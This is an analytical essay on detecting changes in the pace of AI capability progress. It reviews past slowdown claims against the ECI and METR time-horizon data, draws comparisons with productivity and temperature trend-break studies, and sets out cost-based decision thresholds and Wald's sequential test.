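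These positions are closer than they sound, because nobody can measure the ratio precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2. If the upper part of METR's interval is treated as half of a bell curve on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much proof the threshold requires. In the July 2026 version of the policy, as Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra's case is stronger under that wording because AI need only be a plausible cause, but it is still uncertain whether the rate has doubled.

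The evidence that Anthropic had sped up substantially was too weak to rely on in April 2026 but fairly strong by November, about a year after the suspected break. Proving that the pace has more than doubled would take much longer. If the true ratio of the new pace to the old were 2.2, showing that it exceeds 2 would take nearly eleven months at best with scores as frequent and noisy as the ECI's. A company that waited for that proof might not catch a feedback loop in its early stages.

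## How claims of a slowdown since 2023 have held up

Between 2023 and early 2026, people who follow AI suggested at least five times that progress was slowing or would soon slow. No lasting slowdown followed any of them on either the ECI or METR's 50% time horizon. A sixth case for slower progress, from November 2026, is too recent to judge.

### The lull after GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no other model beat it on the ECI for 352 days. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recall in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that many researchers believed at the time that capabilities were plateauing.

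People who claimed a slowdown after GPT-4 had very little data for comparing the pace with earlier years. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, and METR's list of record models has only three before it. The next record on METR's list came 237 days after GPT-4, while the three earlier gaps had lasted 469, 656 and 364 days. The list therefore shows no lull, although METR tested few older models.

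The lull was real on the ECI, where 352 days passed without a new record. Non-reasoning models set an average of 4.6 records a year, and if records arrived at random at that rate (a Poisson process), a gap that long would occur only about 1% of the time. But GPT-4 was about six months ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models, so other companies spent much of the year catching up.

The lull didn't last. METR's list gained four records between late May and December 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the ECI's slope to April 2024, weeks after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead.

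### Reports of a wall in late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than the company had hoped, and that its competitors had similar trouble. Many people concluded that scaling had reached its limit. The evidence came from a handful of unreleased models that outsiders couldn't test, and it concerned only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

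OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its ECI score of 137.63 was about 2 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, so on this metric even the model behind the reports had kept up with the trend for its type. The line has only ten records, and GPT-4.5 itself raises it slightly. o1 had already reached 142.67. By August 2025 the record was 150, a rise of about 11 points a year since o1, compared with about 6 on the non-reasoning line.

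The reports may still have been right about pretraining, since a slowdown in one method doesn't slow the frontier if another method takes over. GPT-4.5 set the last record among non-reasoning models, though companies had also mostly stopped building flagship models of that type.

### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out on 7 August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, includes METR's results for the model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 25 minutes, up from 20.

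Commenters compared these figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published that April. Its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and one commenter couldn't see how any company would reach that. Another pointed out that GPT-5 scored about 75% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of the month.

They were right about the scenario. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about 55 minutes.

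However, progress can fall short of a very fast forecast without slowing down. GPT-5 is almost exactly on the trend line Epoch AI later fitted to the reasoning models. That same month, Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, down from every 185 days in 2024, so progress had been speeding up.

Ten months later, Claude Fable 5 had raised the ECI record from 150 to 162.48, a rate of about 15 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours six months after GPT-5. Even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would mean a doubling time of 150 days.

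### Whether time horizons slowed after o3

A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* suggested that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. The reader's explanation was that reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could easily increase it tenfold, but they couldn't repeat that increase many times.

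The estimated pace after o3 depends heavily on which models and which success rate one compares:

| Models compared | Success rate | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 80% | 20 to 25 | 351 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 50% | 92 to 137 | 197 |
| Grok 4 to GPT-5 | 50% | 110 to 137 | 92 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 92 to 720 | 99 |

Each of the first two rows uses only two models, though someone who looked only at those rows in August 2025 would have seen a sharp slowdown. In the first row, rounding to whole minutes alone allows a doubling time anywhere from about 290 to 440 days. Revisions to the underlying estimates can also change the doubling times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts o3 at around 110 minutes instead of 92. Combining that figure with GPT-5's original 137 minutes would lengthen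 the second row's doubling time from 197 days to 357.

The suggestion turned out to be wrong for the 50% horizon, which was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. The 80% version held up better, at least until February 2026. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had surprised forecasters, but another commenter noticed that the model's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on a log scale, which means steady growth. This is evidence that growth was slower than in the burst before o3, but not that it was still slowing.

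The 50% and 80% horizons can diverge because METR fits b separately for each model in the formula given earlier, log-odds = a − b × log₂(task length). An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon. That gap was 2.2 doublings for o3 and 2.5 for GPT-5. A widening gap means that b is falling, so newer models have improved more on long tasks than their reliability on short ones would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian give every model the same b in the baseline version of their reanalysis. The two horizons then always rise together, so a chart made this way can't show a slowdown at 80% alone.

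Measurement noise is another possible explanation. One commenter noted that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. A strong model's 80% horizon was probably better measured than its 50% horizon, because it falls among shorter tasks, and METR's suite had many more of those.

### The S-curve that put the midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues made the most formal case for a slowdown in February 2026. They took METR's 15 record models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their time horizons:

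h = γ × σ(δ₁·d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function and γ the ceiling. The best fit had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so by this curve the fastest growth was already over. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

Their fit minimises the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. Overestimating the horizon by a factor of two therefore adds 16 to the total squared error for GPT-4 (8 minutes instead of 4), but 18,769 for GPT-5 (274 minutes instead of 137). As a result, the midpoint depends almost entirely on the last few models.

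The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and its parameters were chosen to make this same error small.

They also fitted a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

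In Ge and colleagues' model, the base and reasoning components each follow an S-curve, with midpoints on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, keeps growing while one component after another takes off, and levels off after the last. They acknowledge that the levelling off follows from assuming that no new component arrives, and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

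They acknowledge considerable limitations. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, haven't shown that the two abilities multiply, and left out other sources of progress, such as better training data. They consider both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

The first logistic curve has its midpoint at 6 June 2025. The record horizon was 92 minutes just before that date (o3) and 110 minutes just after it (Grok 4). A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so this curve's ceiling must be about 3.4 hours. Opus 4.5, which came out within a week of the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of about five hours. That one noisy estimate wasn't enough to reject the curve, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was, because even the bottom of its interval was well above the ceiling. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working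 week, which is about 12 times the ceiling if a working week is 40 hours.

The second model did little better. Its projection stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about 3 July 2026, and then levels off. By that date the frontier had been doubling almost twice as fast as the exponential for about two years. The data therefore also count against the original exponential, which supports Ge and colleagues' view that such forecasts are fragile. But a curve fitted before the data show signs of a ceiling gives little information about where that ceiling is.

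### The strongest current case for slower progress

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI agents complete for researchers inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

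The forecasts in this comparison are converted from ECI scores into time horizons, so they aren't METR's own measurements. The first set matches the models that the companies used. The second estimates the time horizon of the whole frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratio changes about fourfold depending on which set is used, and the comparison with matched models is fairer.

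The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If success falls smoothly with task length, the agents' 50% horizon is about two hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon.

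So the 12-minute figure reflects unreliability at least as much as an inability to do long tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model). When success varies this much across kinds of work, even a short task can easily fail. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus similarly complains that the 50% success rate in METR's chart is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

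In an addendum, Naam answers three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a lot. If 15% of the tasks given to an agent are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent couldn't reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

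#### Level and growth

Time horizons below the forecast level do not by themselves show a slower pace of progress. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of the forecast, they would still double just as often, and each milestone would arrive about five doublings late, which is a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Differences this large are also common between kinds of work. METR reported in a January 2026 note that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

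Only Naam's second claim is about growth, and it relies on four months of data from one company. At METR's pace, the horizon should have a little more than doubled in that time. OpenAI's figures could understate the improvement because its researchers don't give agents a fixed set of tasks. If they assign harder work as agents improve, the overall success rate can stay flat while the agents get better at every kind of task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which researchers were assigning longer and more complex work. Success rates rose in several difficulty categories between January and July, although more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

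*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI wasn't yet speeding up Google's research as a whole. Capabilities could still have been rising as fast as before. At Anthropic, METR found that the pace had nearly doubled, though Naam objects to the redactions.

Naam therefore has good evidence that benchmark forecasts greatly overstate what agents can reliably do in real research, but little evidence that progress is slowing. At METR's pace, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would grow to nearly 40 minutes over the next six months. If OpenAI's figure were still below 20 minutes by then on a similar mix of tasks, the case for slower growth in real work would be much stronger.

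### What the failed claims prove

The five earlier claims show that people often announce slowdowns that don't happen, which limits how much a new announcement should change a forecast. Prominent claims appeared in at least three of the six half-years from July 2023 to June 2026, when the frontier wasn't slowing. If claims appear in half of all half-years without a slowdown, the likelihood ratio for a new claim is at most 2, even if a real slowdown would be certain to produce one. Someone who thought a slowdown had a 10% chance should therefore raise that to at most 18% based on the announcement alone. The evidence behind the announcement may justify a larger change.

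We can't tell from the record since 2023 whether forecasters would notice a real slowdown, because no lasting slowdown occurred. A forecaster who never announced one would have a perfect record, even if their method was unable to detect slowdowns. To measure a method's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a slowdown when there is one, forecasters need to test it on simulated slowdowns or real ones from other fields.

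The five failed claims also don't show that the next one will be wrong. Even if they were independent, the true share of correct claims could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). But the same two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, counted against all of the last three claims, so the record is closer to three independent tests than five, and with three the upper limit is 63%.

The list is also selective. People remember the 2024 claims that AI had hit a wall because new models contradicted them so quickly, and they tend to forget sceptics who were right about something narrower, like the commenters who rejected *AI 2027*'s forecast for the end of 2025. Failed predictions of very fast progress also get less attention, such as the suggestion by some that an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025.

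A fairer method is to choose the forecasters first and then score everything they predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This supports the view that people expected too little, but all the forecasts covered the same fast period, and the same people might have looked too optimistic if progress had slowed in 2025.

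## How long slowdowns and speed-ups took to recognise in productivity and temperature data

The recent AI record contains no lasting slowdown, so US labour productivity and global temperature are better tests of how long it takes to recognise one. People have claimed both slowdowns and speed-ups in each series. New figures are published on fixed dates and either series can fall, so a bad year appears as a low number rather than a missing point.

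Economists took about as long to recognise the productivity slowdown of the 1970s as the speed-up of the 1990s. Researchers never established the slowdown in warming that many people saw after 1998, and they took more than ten years to establish a speed-up that probably began around 2013.

### Two changes in US productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In US businesses outside farming, it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s, according to *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004). Those shifts were only about as large as the standard deviation of annual growth.

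Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run growth that forecasters published at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, cut its estimate from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Its estimate was 1.2% in 1995 and still only 1.3% in early 1999, then rose to 2.0% in 2000.

Neither the productivity slowdown nor the speed-up clearly took longer to recognise. If the slowdown began in 1973 and the speed-up in 1995, the usual dates, the Council had made more than half of its eventual revision about four years into the slowdown and four to five years into the speed-up. It printed no estimate in 1975 or 1976, so it may have recognised the slowdown sooner. The Congressional Budget Office had made half of its upward revision by early 1999.

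A simple rule reproduces the forecasts well in both decades:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest year's growth − old estimate),

with λ = 0.115. The rule treats good and bad surprises alike. After a lasting change, it covers on average 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of the distance to the new rate in n years, which is 46% after five years and about 70% after ten.

The actual delays also depended on luck and on the quality of the data. A single bad year cut the rule's estimate from 2.7% to 1.9% in January 1975. In the 1990s the estimate first moved the wrong way, falling from 1.3% in 1995 to 1.0% in 1997, because the early figures were too low. The government first reported productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996, but two years later it revised this to 2.5%.

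In late 1999 it also changed how it measured output, which added 0.4 points a year to measured growth in 1987–1994 and 0.2 points in 1995–1998. Professional forecasters raised their long-run estimates by 0.7 points that winter. They attributed about 0.2 points of that increase to the new method, so that part did not reflect recognition of a speed-up.

Even a perfect test wouldn't have been much faster. In Edge and colleagues' model, productivity follows a random walk with drift, so evidence for a new growth rate accumulates in proportion to time, whereas it would accumulate with the cube of time if productivity varied around a fixed trend line. If the change in growth equals one standard deviation of the yearly noise, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 72% chance of detecting it after five years and needs almost nine years to reach 90%. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity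 Growth* (van Norden, 2010) found, in simulations based on Canadian data, that end-of-sample tests would detect a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points within five years only about half the time.

### What formal tests say about the productivity breaks

In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) formally tested for breaks in durable-goods manufacturing productivity. The series ran monthly from March 1947 to April 2001, according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*. According to van Norden's summary, Hansen found significant evidence of a change in the mid-1990s, dated to about 1994 in some series and 1997 in others, but none of a break in the early 1970s.

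The slowdown was harder to detect on that evidence, but the choice of sector may explain why. Some economists thought the speed-up was mostly confined to computer manufacturing, which would have made it larger in durable goods than in the whole economy. Turner and Boulhol (2010), in *Recent trends and structural breaks in US and EU15 labour productivity growth*, tested data from 1970 to 2007 and found a break in US manufacturing productivity around 1993 but none in the whole US economy. Their data start too late to test the 1973 slowdown well. They cite an analysis of the whole economy from 1950 to 2006 that finds breaks in both 1973 and 1995.

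The evidence for the speed-up also depends on how one treats the business cycle. Van Norden cites an argument that late 1995 was a low point in the cycle, and that growth adjusted for the cycle barely improved over the next four years.

Comparing two economies gave a clearer result. European productivity grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster than US productivity before 1995 and 0.6 points slower afterwards, and Turner and Boulhol found a significant break in that difference. The 2.2-point change was larger than the change in either economy alone, and subtracting one series from the other removes shocks that hit both. But the comparison can't show that the US had sped up, since Europe had also stopped catching up.

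Other economic data can shorten the delay in recognising a change in productivity growth. *Tracking the new economy* added data on consumption and labour compensation and found strong evidence of both the 1970s slowdown and the 1990s speed-up, although productivity data alone were not enough. Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that a model of this kind could detect a change within a year or two. They also concluded that the underlying trend was still strong despite recent weak figures.

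That conclusion didn't last. According to van Norden, in September 2006 the model gave a probability of under 10% that the economy had been in a slow-growth state at the start of that year. By December 2008 the probability for the same date was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%. A method that detects past changes quickly can still give very uncertain estimates of the latest one.

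### The temperature pause after 1998

Global temperature rose more slowly for some years after an unusually warm 1998, and by 2015 researchers had published nearly 50 papers on the "pause" or "hiatus". Few had tested whether the trend had changed. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted joined straight lines to four temperature records and estimated the number and dates of the breaks from the data. They found breaks around 1912, 1940 and 1970, but none in 1998 or 2001, the years usually given as the start of the pause.

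To check whether their method would have detected a real pause, they also generated 100 artificial records in which warming stopped completely in 1998. The method found the extra break in 92% of them.

The check covers only a complete stop, however. With one value a year, m years before a known breakpoint and n years after it, the standard error of the change in slope is approximately

σ × √3 × ((m + n) / (m × n))^(3/2).

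The scatter σ is about 0.1 °C. With 28 years of data from 1970 to 1998 and 17 years afterwards, the standard error of the change in trend is about 0.05 °C per decade. If the long-run trend of 0.16 °C per decade had halved, the change would be only 1.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. The analysis is therefore good evidence that warming didn't stop, but it doesn't rule out that warming slowed by half.

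### The surge after 2013

After record heat in 2023, the debate turned to whether warming had accelerated. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, examined four temperature records up to 2023 and found no change of slope after the 1970s. In the British HadCRUT record, the strongest candidate for a later change was in 2012, when the estimated rate rose 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade.

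The warming rate after 2012 would have had to rise by 107%, to 0.39 °C per decade, for the change to be statistically significant. The required increase was this large partly because Beaulieu and colleagues had searched for the date of the change, which raised the threshold from 2.0 standard errors to 3.1. The observed change was 1.5 standard errors. The test was two-sided, so a slowdown had to be just as large to be significant. Even if warming had stopped completely after 2012, the slope would have changed by only 100%, slightly less than the test required.

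The smallest detectable change depends on when it began and how long the record continues:

| Start of the change | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

These are the smallest estimated changes that would reach significance, so the test would detect a true change of that size only about half the time. Waiting helps much less with a change that began in 1990, because the old trend has only 20 years of data and later data can't make the estimate of that trend more precise. In the formula above, m and n are interchangeable, so a short history before the break limits the test as much as a short one after it.

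The temperature in 2023 stood out immediately because it was above the 99th percentile of what Beaulieu and colleagues' model predicted from earlier years. The change in slope was still far from significant at that point.

In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, used the same test but first removed three natural influences. They modelled temperature as

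long-term trend + volcanic effect + El Niño effect + solar effect + noise.

El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for about a year. Foster and Rahmstorf drew a smooth trend through the data, estimated how the remaining ups and downs varied with independent measurements of the three influences, and subtracted those effects. They then redrew the trend and repeated these steps until the results settled.

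The unadjusted data showed no significant change, even with 2024 included. After adjustment, all five records that Foster and Rahmstorf used showed a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence. Without 2023 and 2024, two of the five still reached 95% confidence, so the adjustment might have revealed the change about nine years after it began.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests treat the adjustment as exact, although some natural variation remains in the adjusted data and the estimated effects are uncertain. In climate models, the average warming trend also rises, from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 in 2013–2025, but individual simulations vary so much that the ranges of trends for the two periods overlap.

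The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Foster and Rahmstorf estimate current warming at 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the record, when they fit a trend with a sharp break, and at 0.25 to 0.29 when they fit a smooth curve. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports two other estimates, both 0.27. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports wide agreement that warming has accelerated, but the statistician Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 study, was less sure.

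Many climate scientists thought warming was speeding up before the surface temperature record could establish it. In 2024 an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to satellite and ocean measurements, which vary less from year to year and already showed the Earth heating up faster.

### Comparing the delays

In the table, the years on the old trend run from the previous break or, for the first change, from the start of the data. The productivity changes are the Council's own revisions.

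| Change | Years on old trend | Yearly noise | Size of change | Time to recognise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity slowdown, 1973 | 26 | About as large as the change | −1.3 points a year | 4–6 years | Widely accepted |
| Productivity speed-up, 1995 | 22 | About as large as the change | +0.9 points a year | 4–5 years | Widely accepted, though formal tests disagree |
| Temperature pause, 1998 | 28 | 0.1 °C | Claimed stop, −0.16 °C per decade | Never established | No stop; a halving can't be ruled out |
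| Temperature surge, 2013 | 43 | 0.1 °C before adjustment | From about 0.2 to 0.25–0.42 °C per decade | 9–11 years, after adjustment | Probably real, size uncertain |

The productivity episodes are the fairer comparison because both changes were real and similar in size, whereas only one of the two temperature changes appears to have been real. The productivity delays are consistent with the earlier result that direction alone makes no difference to how long detection takes. One pair can't prove this, especially since the delays depended on when forecasters published and how the government revised its data.

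If the productivity result applies to AI, an AI slowdown is harder to detect mainly because failed attempts to set a record are missing from the data and because the slope of a trend has less room to fall than to rise.

### What carries over to AI metrics

The latest part of any smoothed trend is unreliable. Economists often smooth a series with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Turner and Boulhol extended their productivity data with high and low forecasts and smoothed each version. The curves began to separate in late 2003, even though they shared the same real data up to 2007. A smoothed curve through ECI scores would have the same problem, so an apparent bend near its end could disappear once scores for the next few models are added.

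Evidence from formal tests can disappear too. Van Norden reran tests for breaks in Canadian productivity using the data available in each quarter. Most of the significant results came during recessions and soon vanished. Strong evidence of a change in 1999 persisted until May 2002, when a revision of the output figures removed it.

A trend that starts from an unusually high value will also look too flat. If the first of k evenly spaced scores is e points too high, the fitted slope falls by

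6e / (k × (k + 1))

per interval. A starting year 0.15 °C above the trend would lower a 15-year warming trend by about 0.04 °C per decade, a quarter of the long-run rate. On the ECI, a first record 2 points too high would lower the slope through four records by about 4 points a year. Forecasters who measure progress since a famous model are especially exposed to this error, because models often become famous for being ahead of the trend.

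Removing known noise is probably the most useful technique to borrow. Halving the ECI's scatter would shorten the ideal delay for detecting a halved slope from 5.6 months to 3.5, as much as quadrupling the number of records would. A forecaster could adjust scores for which benchmarks each model was tested on or how much computation each test allowed. Thirteen records are too few to estimate these effects, so the forecaster would have to estimate them from the much larger set of all tested models.

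The adjustment must not remove progress. El Niño comes and goes independently of the long-term warming trend, but larger training runs are one of the reasons AI improves. If a forecaster subtracted the effect of training compute, the adjusted scores would not show a slowdown caused by slower compute growth.

Temperature and productivity figures are published on a fixed schedule, whereas AI companies can withhold or postpone results until the numbers look better. Researchers can also use decades of temperature and productivity data to check how often a method raises false alarms, while the ECI's reasoning trend has less than two years of records in Epoch AI's September fit.

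The long delays in productivity and temperature data don't carry over to AI capability trends either. With the scatter and estimated change in slope of the HadCRUT temperature data, the earlier formula gives a delay of about 13 years, even if the old trend is known exactly. For a halving of the ECI's slope, it gives less than six months. More frequent data explain only part of the difference. The gap from the old trend also grows faster relative to the scatter: by about 0.9 times the scatter with each new record score after the ECI's slope halves, compared with only about 0.1 times the scatter each year for temperature.

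## How to set different thresholds for slowdowns and jumps

Equally strong evidence should change a forecaster's beliefs equally, whether it points to a slowdown or a speed-up. For example, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of either one should raise its probability from 10% to 31%. Thresholds are for decisions, such as announcing a change, triggering a policy or revising a plan, and the downsides of those decisions can differ between a slowdown and a speed-up.

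Confusing beliefs with decisions leads to mistakes in both directions. A safety team afraid of missing a speed-up may call a 10% chance "likely", while a forecaster afraid of announcing a slowdown too early may ignore months of weak evidence for one. Both could instead report the probability they believe and decide separately how high it has to be before they act.

### Why quiet months should change a forecast

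Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up a 20% chance. If there is a speed-up, a jump within six months has an 80% chance. Without one, it has a 5% chance. The overall chance of a jump is then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%.

If a jump comes, the probability of a speed-up rises to 0.16/0.20, or 80%. If none comes, it falls to 0.04/0.80, or 5%. The average of these, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the starting probability:

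0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

This is true of any evidence and is called conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster who expects next month's data to raise the probability on average should raise it now. If an unlikely observation would raise the probability a lot, failing to see it must therefore lower the probability a little. Here a jump would add 60 points, so its absence, which is four times as likely, must subtract 15.

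The decline should also be gradual. The table assumes that a jump is equally likely in every month that hasn't yet had one.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a speed-up if there has been no jump by the end of the month | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Probability if the first jump comes in that month | 87% | 84% | 80% | 76% | 71% | 65% |

A forecaster who raised the probability of a speed-up from 20% to 80% after a jump, but left it at 20% after six quiet months, would average 32% if the chance of a jump were one in five. Repeating this would push the forecast towards a speed-up even if the pace never changed. The opposite mistake is to treat every long gap between records as a sign of a slowdown without lowering the probability of a slowdown when records arrive on time.

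### How costs set the threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the pace has changed. Acting is a mistake if it hasn't, and the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Waiting is a mistake if it has, and the expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper on average when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with having made the right choice. The table gives three examples with invented costs and the likelihood ratio each would require if the prior probability of the change were 10%.

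| Decision | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run extra safety tests after a possible speed-up | 1 : 4 | 20% | 2.25 |
| Announce that the trend has changed | 1 : 1 | 50% | 9 |
| Cancel a safeguard because progress seems to have slowed | 9 : 1 | 90% | 81 |

The required evidence differs by a factor of 36, although the starting belief is the same in every row. The harm from each kind of error also depends on who is deciding. A company that builds data centres could lose a lot by believing in a speed-up that isn't real, so it might want stronger evidence for a speed-up than for a slowdown.

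The best argument for a low threshold for acceleration warnings is that some responses take time but use few resources. An AI company can run extra tests or bring forward a review, and stop if the next model is back on trend. If it waits for proof of a speed-up, it may have less time to prepare while models are improving faster. Anthropic's low threshold for research automation follows similar reasoning.

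The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and produced the *AI 2027* scenario, set a low bar for publishing its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). The group published quickly because it considered the topic urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

One argument against a low threshold is that most of the warnings may be wrong. A warning issued as soon as the probability reaches 20% is false about four times in five. If false alarms make people pay less attention to later warnings, the harm goes beyond wasted tests. If that made a false alarm as harmful as a miss, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. A low threshold is also easy to cross when the change was already fairly plausible. Starting from 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 is enough to reach 20%, and almost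 any impressive product launch could be evidence that strong.

Company announcements are a particular problem because companies benefit from them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, executives said the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, gave it 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship and 5 points below the leading model.

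A low threshold is therefore easiest to defend when the response does little harm and can be reversed, and when the warning states the probability. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development. That would do much more harm if they were wrong, so by the formula it needs either a higher probability or a much greater harm from doing nothing. They argue that doing nothing would be that harmful, because they expect that companies would fail to align an AI that could replace human researchers.

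### Wald's two boundaries

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that collects evidence until it is strong enough in either direction. The forecaster multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops at one of two boundaries:

- declare a change if the product reaches (1 − β)/α
- drop the suspicion if the product falls to β/(1 − α)

Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the permitted chance of missing a real change.

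The upper boundary, A, follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. Any data that reach it are at least A times as probable with a change as without one, so the chance of reaching it must also be at least A times as high. That chance is 1 − β with a change and α without one, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The argument for the lower boundary is the same with the two hypotheses swapped. Both values are approximate because the likelihood ratio moves in steps and usually overshoots the boundary.

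With α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. For a small lasting jump with Gaussian noise, Wald's test needs fewer records on average than a fixed-length test with the same error rates: 38% fewer if the jump is real and 57% fewer if it isn't.

The boundaries depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Someone designing an early warning of a speed-up might accept α = 20% to get β down to 5%, which gives boundaries of 4.75 and 0.06. Someone thinking of cancelling a safeguard after a slowdown might want α = 1% and β = 20%, which gives boundaries of 80 and 0.20.

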